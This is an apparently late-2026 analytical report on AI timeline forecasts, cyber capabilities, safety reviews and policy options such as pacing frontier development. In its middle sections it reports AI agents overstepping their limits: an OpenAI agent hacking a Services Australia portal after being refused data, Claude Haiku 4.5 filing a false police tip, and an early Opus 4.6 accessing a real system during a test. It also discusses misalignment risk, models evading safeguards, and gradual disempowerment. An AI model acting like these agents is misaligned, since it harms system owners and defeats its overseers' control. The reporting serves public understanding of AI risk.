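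Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed part of that delay. METR had revised its tasks, and new models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the 80% horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one. That change alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate.

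Forecasts like this depend heavily on whether each doubling takes as long as the last. Going from a two-hour horizon to a work-year of 2,000 hours takes about ten doublings. If the first takes four months and the rest take equally long, the total is 40 months. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is 26 months, and if each takes 10% more, it is 64. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing this one assumption in the AI Futures Model could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative model has 8 parameters instead of 33 and predicts that AI will do nearly all AI research by about 2032.

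The group acknowledged this weakness in August. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave most weight to coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assumed that the part above 1 grows exponentially:

months until Automated Coder = D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is today's uplift, U is the uplift at which a company has an Automated Coder, and D is the time that u − 1 takes to double. Kokotajlo estimated that u was 2, U was 20 and D was five months, which puts an Automated Coder 21 months away, in May 2028. If today's uplift is only 1.2, near the top of what METR's early-2026 trial suggested, it is 33 months away. If uplift is 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in April, it is 13 months away. The range from 13 to 33 months is still wide, but much narrower than 2028 to 2049.

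The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. This milestone is harder than the Automated Coder, so coding should be automated by then too. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. The November update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

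Their main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which they took to mean that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, the most aggressive version of their AI Futures Model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They therefore ran several simpler forecasts. Extending recent trends in AI's research judgement, or in the share of Anthropic's work that AI does, put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher in the second half of 2027. Extending the uplift that staff reported put it in mid-2028. The AI Futures Model gave February 2027 when they kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7 figure.

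The agreement among these results is less convincing than it seems. Most rely on information from one company, including its employees' impressions of their own productivity. The February date comes from the few simulations that happened to fit a result that was very unlikely under the model, and the group hasn't worked out why the model was wrong. If the correct acceleration is the 1.4 that METR found when it included all developers, AI's contribution is closer to 1.3 than 1.7, and much of the argument for 2027 no longer holds. A Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is a serious possibility, but the evidence doesn't justify treating it as the most likely outcome.

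### How widely do other forecasts differ?

Others who took METR's findings seriously were more cautious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz also thinks much of the sudden change in opinion was overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing faster research for months. Cotra observed that, under a naive extrapolation in which the acceleration kept compounding, superintelligence would arrive within a year.

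The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed his mind in November. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median forecast for full automation was 2040.

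Broader panels expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, surveyed in April and May, gave a median date of 2050. The panel's definition of AGI required a commercial system to outperform 90% of professionals in every non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, at no more than five times the cost.

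The panel nevertheless came to expect a larger impact from AI. It rates AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered in both the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants changed their forecast by no more than one point. All of them answered before METR's report on Anthropic.

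The wording of a question can change the answer by decades. Sarma and colleagues describe a large 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap seems far too long to be explained by slow adoption alone, and the survey team had found that rephrasing the same definition could shift estimates by 10 to 15 years. Both medians were earlier than in the previous year's survey, by 13 years for outperforming people and 48 for full automation.

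Few prominent forecasts give a date for job losses. One that does is Amodei's, who told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In Karger's survey, economists expected 6% unemployment in 2030 even with rapid AI progress, and AI experts expected 8% in 2050 in the same scenario. Amodei's forecast is therefore extreme even compared with those of AI experts, although the survey included only 27 people from the companies building AI.

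### How accurate have past forecasts been?

Forecasts of time horizons have missed in both directions. Cotra first forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, which Claude Mythos Preview may already have reached that spring. After seeing Opus 4.6, Cotra guessed on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. METR's November figure was about 40 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the first forecast was about three months too slow and the second about five months too fast.

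Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has also both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) said that an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025 had seemed plausible, but AI did not reach it until about February 2026. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he wrote that he had underestimated AI on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check. He had expected time horizons on these tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but they were about twenty times as long. On ordinary tasks inside AI companies, he thought time horizons were a half to a third as long as on METR's.

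In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that events were moving at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, an estimate they later raised to 75%. The scenario had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, but the best score was 74.5%. Respondents to a separate survey predicted 88% by the end of that year, and the result was 81%. Time horizons were almost exactly on pace with the model behind the scenario, but well behind the group's published graph, which contained an error.

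By November, the group calculated that AI was speeding up research as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. In February, this speedup had been one of the areas where actual progress was behind the scenario. The change could reflect a real acceleration, better evidence or an overestimate by METR, and it shows that extrapolating from one overall "pace" is risky.

These examples suggest that short-range capability forecasts tend to be wrong by months. Forecasters can extend a measured trend, check the result within a year and correct their forecasts. They have a much weaker record on when AI will automate a whole kind of work, because nobody knows what time horizon or test score that requires. Kokotajlo's April revision shows how one impressive model can change a forecaster's view of both the capability required and the speed of progress.

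Economic forecasts have underestimated AI revenue but overestimated how soon jobs would be lost. Forecasters in the 2025 survey predicted only about half the revenue that leading AI companies went on to earn. But radiologists still have jobs a decade after Hinton's warning, and in McKinsey's surveys, fewer than half as many respondents reported staff cuts from AI as had expected them a year earlier. Companies can buy AI long before they reorganise around it or cut staff, so a forecaster who correctly predicts AI's capabilities and sales could still be years too early about jobs.

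Amodei's forecast runs until May 2030, but employment would have to fall much faster than it has so far for the forecast to come true. In the ADP payroll data, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations has fallen by only about 3% a year since late 2022. Even if AI caused all of that decline, their employment would have to fall by about 14% a year from now on to reach half its 2022 level by May 2030. That could happen if agents suddenly became reliable enough to replace beginners.

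The economists' forecasts will be harder to check. Their pooled 80% range for the participation rate in 2030 is 56.9% to 65.2% overall, and 53.1% to 64.4% if AI progress is rapid. Any result between 57% and 64% would fit both ranges, so the 2030 rate may be little help in judging whether economists understood AI's effects, unless those effects are much larger than most of them expect.

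## How do capability gains raise the stakes of policy decisions?

A more capable AI model can do more good or more harm, so decisions about who may use it and how carefully its developer guards it matter more. The evidence for this is strongest in computer security, where models already break into systems. It is weakest for the claim that people could permanently lose influence over their own economies and governments, although that loss would be the hardest to repair.

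### The decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general sale. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and others access so that they could look for weaknesses in their own products first (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks*, 2026). The independent developer Willison accepted Anthropic's reasoning that the software industry needed time to prepare (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026).

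An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, a program or input that uses the flaw to do something the system's owner doesn't allow. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) assesses these two skills separately. To measure exploit writing, Epoch combined about fifteen security benchmarks into an index like the ECI. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, also found an improvement, especially in simulated attacks with many stages.

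The gain in finding flaws is less clear. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 3.6 times as many serious flaws as the 2025 baseline. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million of free use, so these organisations may have found more flaws simply because they searched harder. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI tools.

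AI that is better at writing exploits increases the risk of attacks even if the number of software flaws stays the same. When a software maker publishes a repair, attackers can study it to find the flaw and then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Suppose users take up to 20 days to install a repair and attackers take 30 days to write an exploit, so everyone is protected in time. If AI cuts the attackers' work to two days, the slowest users are exposed for 18 days. Epoch AI expects that if models capable of this became widely available, software makers and users would have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks.

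Defenders benefit from the same skills. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models did a year's worth of its testing in under three weeks. Releasing such a model helps attackers, while withholding it leaves most software makers without the best available tool. A wrong decision either way therefore does more harm than it did with weaker models.

A restriction also loses its value as other developers catch up. Epoch's central estimate is that a model on the earlier trend would match Mythos Preview at writing exploits in about November 2026, with an interval from July 2026 to May 2027. Anthropic was therefore deciding how to use a head start of months without knowing how long it would last.

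### Safety that depends on what models can't do

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it is unable to cause a catastrophe, because safeguards would stop it, or because it wouldn't try. So far, outside reviewers have relied mostly on the first argument.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of July 2026. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The reviewers, writing for METR, thought Anthropic was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and based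 only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing.

METR had already taken a similar position in its May review of a different risk, that a model might automate research and development (METR, 2026). It agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe this way, but said Anthropic's evidence did not establish this, partly because the company relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement instead on its own tests of the model and on the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field.

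A simple formula shows why this is a fragile kind of safety:

chance of catastrophe = chance the model tries × chance it is able × chance nobody stops it

Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 10% chance of trying, a 0.1% chance of being able to succeed and a 50% chance of escaping the safeguards. The risk is 1 in 20,000. If a later model has a 20% chance of being able to succeed, the risk rises to 1 in 100. To return to the earlier level, the developer would have to make the product of the other two probabilities 200 times smaller. This would be difficult because nobody can yet measure a model's intentions well. A more capable model may also be better at avoiding detection, which would raise its chance of escaping the safeguards.

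Opus 4.6 doesn't become much more dangerous over time. Better tools may make it more capable, but METR's conclusion about it should mostly hold. However, the developer has to make a new argument for each successor, and outside reviews take time. Jurkovic and colleagues published their review of the July models in late October, and Anthropic released the stronger Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

AI models could remain unable to cause a catastrophe for years if doing so requires far more skill than they have today. But the gap may be small, since METR thinks the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

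### Mistakes that companies found months later

If companies noticed harmful behaviour at once, they could correct many mistakes cheaply. Several incidents in 2026 suggest that they often don't.

In June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, then hacked into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents released to parliament.

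| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

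Detection took up to 54 of the 92 days. OpenAI then waited about a month to tell the agency, in an email to a mailbox for public tip-offs, and the news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Faster detection alone would therefore have solved only part of the problem. Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI* that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called both the delay and the way OpenAI gave notice unacceptable. At METR's latest doubling time, agents' time horizons grow by about 80% in 92 days.

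The second case involved a much weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. On 18 July, Anthropic had it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site, according to the Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. Filling in a form takes little skill, so this is evidence of poor monitoring rather than growing capability.

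A third incident took longer to find. In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's system during a security test. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 transcripts missed the case, and that staff found it in August while collecting records for METR. By then Opus 4.6 had been on sale for six months. Anthropic later scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, though Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan's first stage flagged.

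None of these incidents is known to have caused serious harm. OpenAI found no sign that its agent had read patients' records or kept a way back into the portal. But if a more capable agent did set up lasting access, a similar delay could give it twelve weeks inside a system before the owner heard about it.

### What would be hard to undo?

Some effects could be hard to reverse even if everyone noticed them. *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that small advances in AI could cause an "effectively irreversible loss of human influence" without a sudden takeover.

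One argument starts from the fact that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Employers need workers, who can therefore ask for more pay or go on strike. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so they have reason to keep citizens reasonably content. If AI does the work instead, employers and governments have less reason to serve people, even if every AI system obeys its owner. People's loss of influence in one area can then weaken their influence in another. For example, companies that need few workers could spend their profits on lobbying for laws that make it easier to replace the rest.

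Suppose a worker produces $100,000 of value a year. If there is no substitute for the worker, the worker and the employer can settle on any wage up to that amount. If AI can do the same job for $15,000, the employer has little reason to pay a person more than that, and a strike is no longer much of a threat. The worker regains bargaining power only if AI gets more expensive, the law restricts its use, or the worker finds work AI can't do.

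In 1939 the richest Americans held as large a share of wealth as economists expect them to hold by 2050 if AI progress is rapid. Their share later fell, but at a time when employers and armies needed millions of people. If AI removes that need, the earlier fall is a weaker guide to whether such concentration would reverse again.

Dependence on AI systems could also be hard to reverse because skilled workers take years to train. In a profession that takes ten years to learn, employers might stop hiring beginners because AI does their work. If they changed their minds fifteen years later, they would need another ten years to train the first replacements, and many of the experienced staff would have retired. This could happen without anyone seizing power or intending harm. The fall in hiring of young Americans for jobs exposed to AI could be an early step toward this, though it is still uncertain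 how much of the fall AI caused.

Critics reply that other institutions would correct the damage. Governments could tax AI companies, voters could replace governments that refused, and ordinary people could own shares in the firms that no longer employ them. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit accepts that each correction is reasonable alone, but argues that each relies on an institution that may itself be becoming less dependent on people. That is a good answer to anyone who trusts a single safeguard, but it doesn't show that all the safeguards would weaken together. Pensioners, for instance, have kept a great deal of political influence without working.

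Another objection is that people with trustworthy AI advisers would get a warning and act on it. But a warning may not be enough, since a country that restricts AI on its own could lose business to one that doesn't. Sceptics also point out that people's control has always been partial. Even now, a majority of citizens can't reliably make a company switch off a data centre.

The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence supports only a small part of it. Employment data don't yet show that employers in general need fewer people, let alone that governments have become less responsive as a result. The possibility of permanent disempowerment is a reason to watch which forms of influence depend on people's work, but the evidence is too thin to forecast it.

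### Do the stakes depend on capability or on deployment?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that greater capability doesn't by itself raise the stakes, because a model's power depends on what people allow it to do. Organisations try an untested system on minor decisions before trusting it with important ones, and they withdraw it if it fails. Slow adoption therefore gives society time to find mistakes while few people depend on the technology.

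Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that developers can make a model safe in isolation. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is selling shoes or running a fraud. A spam filter can block the fraudulent email whichever model wrote it. They prefer many such defences to letting only a few groups control powerful models, which they think would make society more fragile.

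The incidents of 2026 partly support them. In Anthropic's security tests, the models reached real systems because someone had left an internet connection open. Closing it would have prevented the harm without any change to the models.

But these incidents happened during the developers' own testing and research, so hospitals and banks could not have prevented them by adopting AI cautiously. The damage a model can do through an open connection also depends on its capability. GPT-2, the 2019 model that wrote short passages of text, could not have broken into the Medicare portal no matter how long OpenAI left it connected.

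For deliberate misuse, the two views fit into one calculation:

expected harm = number of users × share who would misuse the model × harm each could do

Suppose one user in 100,000 would attempt a serious attack. If a developer gives a model to 1,000 people at selected companies, the chance that any of them is an attacker is about 1%. If ten million people use it, about a hundred of them are likely to be attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that deployment matters a great deal, but the harm each attacker could do still grows with capability. The developer also loses control over the number of users if someone steals the model or publishes a similar one.

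Slow adoption also protects less against attacks than against accidents. AI has to spread through thousands of hospitals before it changes healthcare, but a single criminal group can use it without waiting for a regulator or redesigning a workplace. Defenders can also adopt AI quickly, and the largest, such as Apple and Microsoft, have far more money than most attackers, but small hospitals with old software benefit less.

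### Were earlier warnings exaggerated?

Developers have raised alarms before. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It released the model that November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

Some security specialists thought people were overreacting again, this time to Mythos Preview. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), Isaac Evans, who runs the security company Semgrep, called the model "a real technical advance" but said the response went beyond what anyone knew about its practical effects. In Axios's *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), early users said that people still had to direct the models and check their results. The post *Against credulous AI hype* argues that readers should treat claims made at a model's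 release as advertising. Even Wiblin put the chance of exaggeration at 50% when he answered criticism of his own early coverage in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

These are good reasons to discount Anthropic's descriptions, but they count for less against the measurements by Epoch and the AI Security Institute, which had no model to sell. The comparison with GPT-2 is weak because Mythos Preview's time horizon is more than 28,000 times GPT-2's. A month after the Axios report, OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal when its task was to research medical spending. The break-in shows that some attacks no longer need a person to direct them, though one vulnerable website doesn't prove that agents can defeat strong defences unaided.

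People who gave the warnings can also say that little went wrong because companies took precautions. That defence could excuse any failed prediction, so it needs evidence of specific harm that the precautions prevented. The jump in serious flaws recorded during Project Glasswing is some evidence, since attackers can't use a flaw once everyone has installed the fix. To settle whether the precautions prevented harm, researchers would have to determine how many of those flaws attackers could have found and exploited with the models they already had.

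## Should governments act before the effects are visible?

Governments have good reason to act before AI's effects are visible if a measure is cheap and easy to reverse, so the case for better data and a sounder safety net is already fairly strong. Costly or permanent measures need much stronger evidence that large effects are near. Whether to slow the development of frontier models depends on how soon dangerous capabilities will arrive and whether companies and countries would slow down together.

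The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee the harm it will do. Once the harm is clear, so many people rely on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the same problem applied to AI. Collingridge doubted that better forecasts would solve it and advised decision-makers to prefer choices they could correct later.

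### What changes while a law is passing?

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet a neighbour. He writes that AI models could hardly program four years ago and now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies.

How far AI advances before a law takes effect depends on how quickly time horizons double. If a law takes 18 months to pass and come into force, time horizons would grow 32-fold at METR's latest estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time, or about sixfold at the seven-month doubling time in METR's first paper. A law written for today's agents, which can do week-long tasks, would then apply to agents that can do tasks of about 32 weeks at the faster rate, or six weeks at the slower one.

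Eighteen months is quick for a major law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared in between, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models.

But these factors measure task length, not harm. An agent that can do tasks 32 times as long may do no extra damage if nobody gives it access to anything important, or far more than 32 times the damage if it can now break into a bank. Other measures of the same progress change much more slowly. In the FutureTech study of office tasks, AI's failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years, so a failure rate of 30% would fall only to about 20% over 18 months. A law on autonomous hacking might be outdated by the time it came into force, even if one on office automation still fit.

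### How likely would early effects have to be?

The choice between acting and waiting depends on how bad each mistake would be. The costs below are illustrative and in arbitrary units.

| | Large effects in two years | Large effects in fifteen years |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 30 | 20 |
| Wait for evidence | 100 | 0 |

If the effects come early, acting now still results in a loss of 30, because no policy prevents all the harm. If the effects take fifteen years, the government loses 20 on a measure it didn't yet need, when it could have waited and acted with better information.

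Let p be the probability of early effects. Acting costs 30p + 20(1 − p) on average and waiting costs 100p, so acting is cheaper if p is above 22%. More generally, the probability needed is

C / (C + B)

where C is the extra cost of acting if the effects come late (here 20) and B is the net saving if they come early (here 70). The next table applies this to other kinds of measure, again with invented costs.

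| Measure | C | B | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A permanent rule that does lasting damage if mistaken | 100 | 70 | 59% |
| The measure above | 20 | 70 | 22% |
| A weaker measure that expires after three years | 4 | 50 | 7% |
| Better data collection | 0.2 | 10 | 2% |

A reversible measure is justified at a much lower probability of early effects, even if it does less good. This means people with very different forecasts can support some of the same measures. Anyone who puts the chance of early effects at 40% would support every measure except the permanent rule. An economist who gives rapid AI progress a 14% chance, and thinks one such case in five would soon bring heavy job losses, would put the chance of those losses at about 3%, which is still enough to justify collecting better data.

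The harm from premature action is easy to underrate. Rules can protect large companies that can afford to comply, or target the wrong risk. They can also delay benefits. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay in favour of slowing down, mentions that Amodei's father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. A temporary measure may also be hard to repeal once some people profit from it, in which case its real C is higher than it looked.

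The harm from waiting is just as hard to estimate. If early effects were ten times as harmful, and acting now prevented the same share of the harm, a 3% chance of early effects would justify the measure in the first table. People who fear an irreversible loss of human control therefore want to act even if the chance is small. But this reasoning could justify almost any rule if the rule's supporters can choose the size of the harm, so they need evidence for how large the harm would be as well as when the effects would arrive.

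### Does gradual automation leave time to adapt?

Matthias Mertens, who led the FutureTech study, told Murray its main lesson is that "this gives us time". If AI improves a little at everything instead of suddenly mastering whole occupations, workers and governments can see the change coming. Some workers would have more time than others, since AI succeeded on fewer than half of the legal tasks but more than 70% of the text-based tasks in installation, maintenance and repair.

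History gives this view some support. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) measured how quickly the mix of American jobs has changed since 1880. Steam power and electricity transformed it, but over decades. The years from 1990 to 2017 were less disruptive than any earlier period they measured. But they also found four signs that change had recently sped up.

The strongest reply is that warning time helps only if people notice the warning and use it. CFG's *Preparing for AI labour shocks should be a resilience priority for Europe*, a 2025 think-tank analysis, argues that national statistics lag what individual firms are doing, so a government that waits for them could miss its chance to prepare. How much warning is enough also depends on the person. A student who began a four-year degree this autumn will graduate in 2030, when FutureTech projects that AI will do most text-based tasks acceptably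 at least 88% of the time. In the O-ring model, even steady progress on tasks can lead to job losses that come close together.

Although gradual progress is a good argument against emergency restrictions on office software, it is a poor reason to delay preparation. CFG recommends stress tests like those regulators use for banks. Governments would assume that half of knowledge work becomes automatable within three to five years, instead of the usual 20 to 25, and check whether benefit offices could cope if finance, administration and professional services cut staff at the same time. Such a test costs little, and its findings would also be useful in an ordinary recession.

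### Which measures would help workers?

Economists prefer narrow measures to broad ones. In the 2026 survey by Karger and colleagues, 71.8% of economists supported retraining for workers affected by AI, 37.4% supported a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) and 13.7% supported a government job guarantee. The public supported both kinds of measure. The economists' preferences fit their forecasts, since retraining makes sense if people can move to other jobs, but much less sense if AI can soon do those jobs too.

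Wage insurance has better evidence behind it than most proposals. When people lose a job and take one that pays less, it covers part of the difference. In the American programme for workers displaced by foreign trade, someone who went from $50,000 a year to $40,000 could get up to half the difference, or $5,000 a year, for two years. Karger and colleagues cite a study by Hyman, Kovak and Leive that compared workers on either side of the programme's age limit. Eligible workers were out of work for 1.26 fewer quarters (nearly four months) and earned over $18,000 more in total. The researchers concluded that the programme paid for itself.

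Wage insurance does nothing for a graduate who never got a first job, because there is no previous wage to insure. So far the clearest change in American employment is that firms hire fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI, and help designed for dismissed workers would not reach most of the young people who weren't hired.

Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden, has a proposal that would reach this group. Irwin and Brown report that he wants governments to aim for full employment instead of relying on cash to compensate people for lost work. Revenue from AI's productivity gains would pay for new jobs in caregiving, education and public services. He argues that workers can demand better pay and conditions when employers compete for staff. The American Prospect's *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), by congressman Greg Casar, similarly calls for a mass employment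 programme funded by taxing AI.

The cost would be large but not absurd. Employing 1.5 million people, the number of white-collar jobs that the Burning Glass Institute considers missing, would cost $90 billion a year at $60,000 each. That is nearly half of the $200 billion in annualised revenue that Anthropic and OpenAI were on track to reach this year, so a tax on those two companies alone couldn't easily pay for it. Laid-off analysts also might not want to be carers, or be good at it.

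Cash support is simpler and reaches people who can't work, but a universal version is much more expensive. Paying $1,000 a month to all 270 million Americans aged 16 and over would cost $3.2 trillion a year, sixteen times that AI revenue. The government could hardly afford this until AI had made the economy much richer. Payments limited to people without work could start sooner and expand if job losses grew.

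In *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, Sperling distinguishes disruption in which millions of people lose their jobs from a future with far less work for everyone. Retraining and wage insurance suit disruption, while a future with little work would need large-scale cash payments or public employment. A government that doesn't know which is coming can start with policy fixes that would help in either case. In Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, the labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards doubts that AI will create a permanently idle class, but still thinks the government should fix the safety net now.

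### How much time would slowing down buy?

For frontier models, acting late may not work at all, because nobody can recall a stolen model or undo an attack. Several AI companies now say they want to slow down, but their first steps are small.

Anthropic has delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. In remarks quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company says it wants time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and that no incident prompted the decision. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

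In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates for the AI Futures Project that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks its model slightly understates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers keep working, with help from existing models, and can use what they learn when training starts. The delay could still be useful if Anthropic spends it making its weights harder to steal, because the next model would have all of that protection from its first day.

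In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the idea with the AI Futures Project's model, so their results are not an independent check on Lifland's.

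| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60–90 for Lifland) | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait for each model hopelessly inadequate. Even over six generations of models, the waits add up to only 84 days, and their effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In September, Amodei had hoped that pacing might buy an extra year or two. If the delay to superintelligence grows in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would need a wait of nearly six months.

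These numbers reflect a disagreement about how much time is needed to make AI safe. Amodei thinks companies can make the risks very small with the right choices, and he rejects a full pause as infeasible and likely to let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, so he would pause research as soon as possible and seek an international deal, resuming only if China refused. Lifland's plan allows for alignment research failing, while Amodei's depends on it succeeding quickly. But Amodei's is easier to carry out, because Lifland's requires the American and Chinese governments to trust each other.

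### Could companies agree on a limit?

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed something broader than a delay. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which companies could raise as their safeguards improved. Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

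perplexity = e^(average of −ln q)

Here q is the probability the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that came next. If q is always one eighth, the perplexity is 8, as if the model were choosing at random among eight options. Lower perplexity is better. It changes smoothly as models improve, and every developer already tracks it during pretraining.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the idea and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but sees three drawbacks. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), summarises them. The most serious is that perplexity does not measure what models learn from reinforcement learning after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 predicted text about equally well, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's internal capability index and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored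 137, while o3 scored 149, so a perplexity limit would have stopped the weaker model first.

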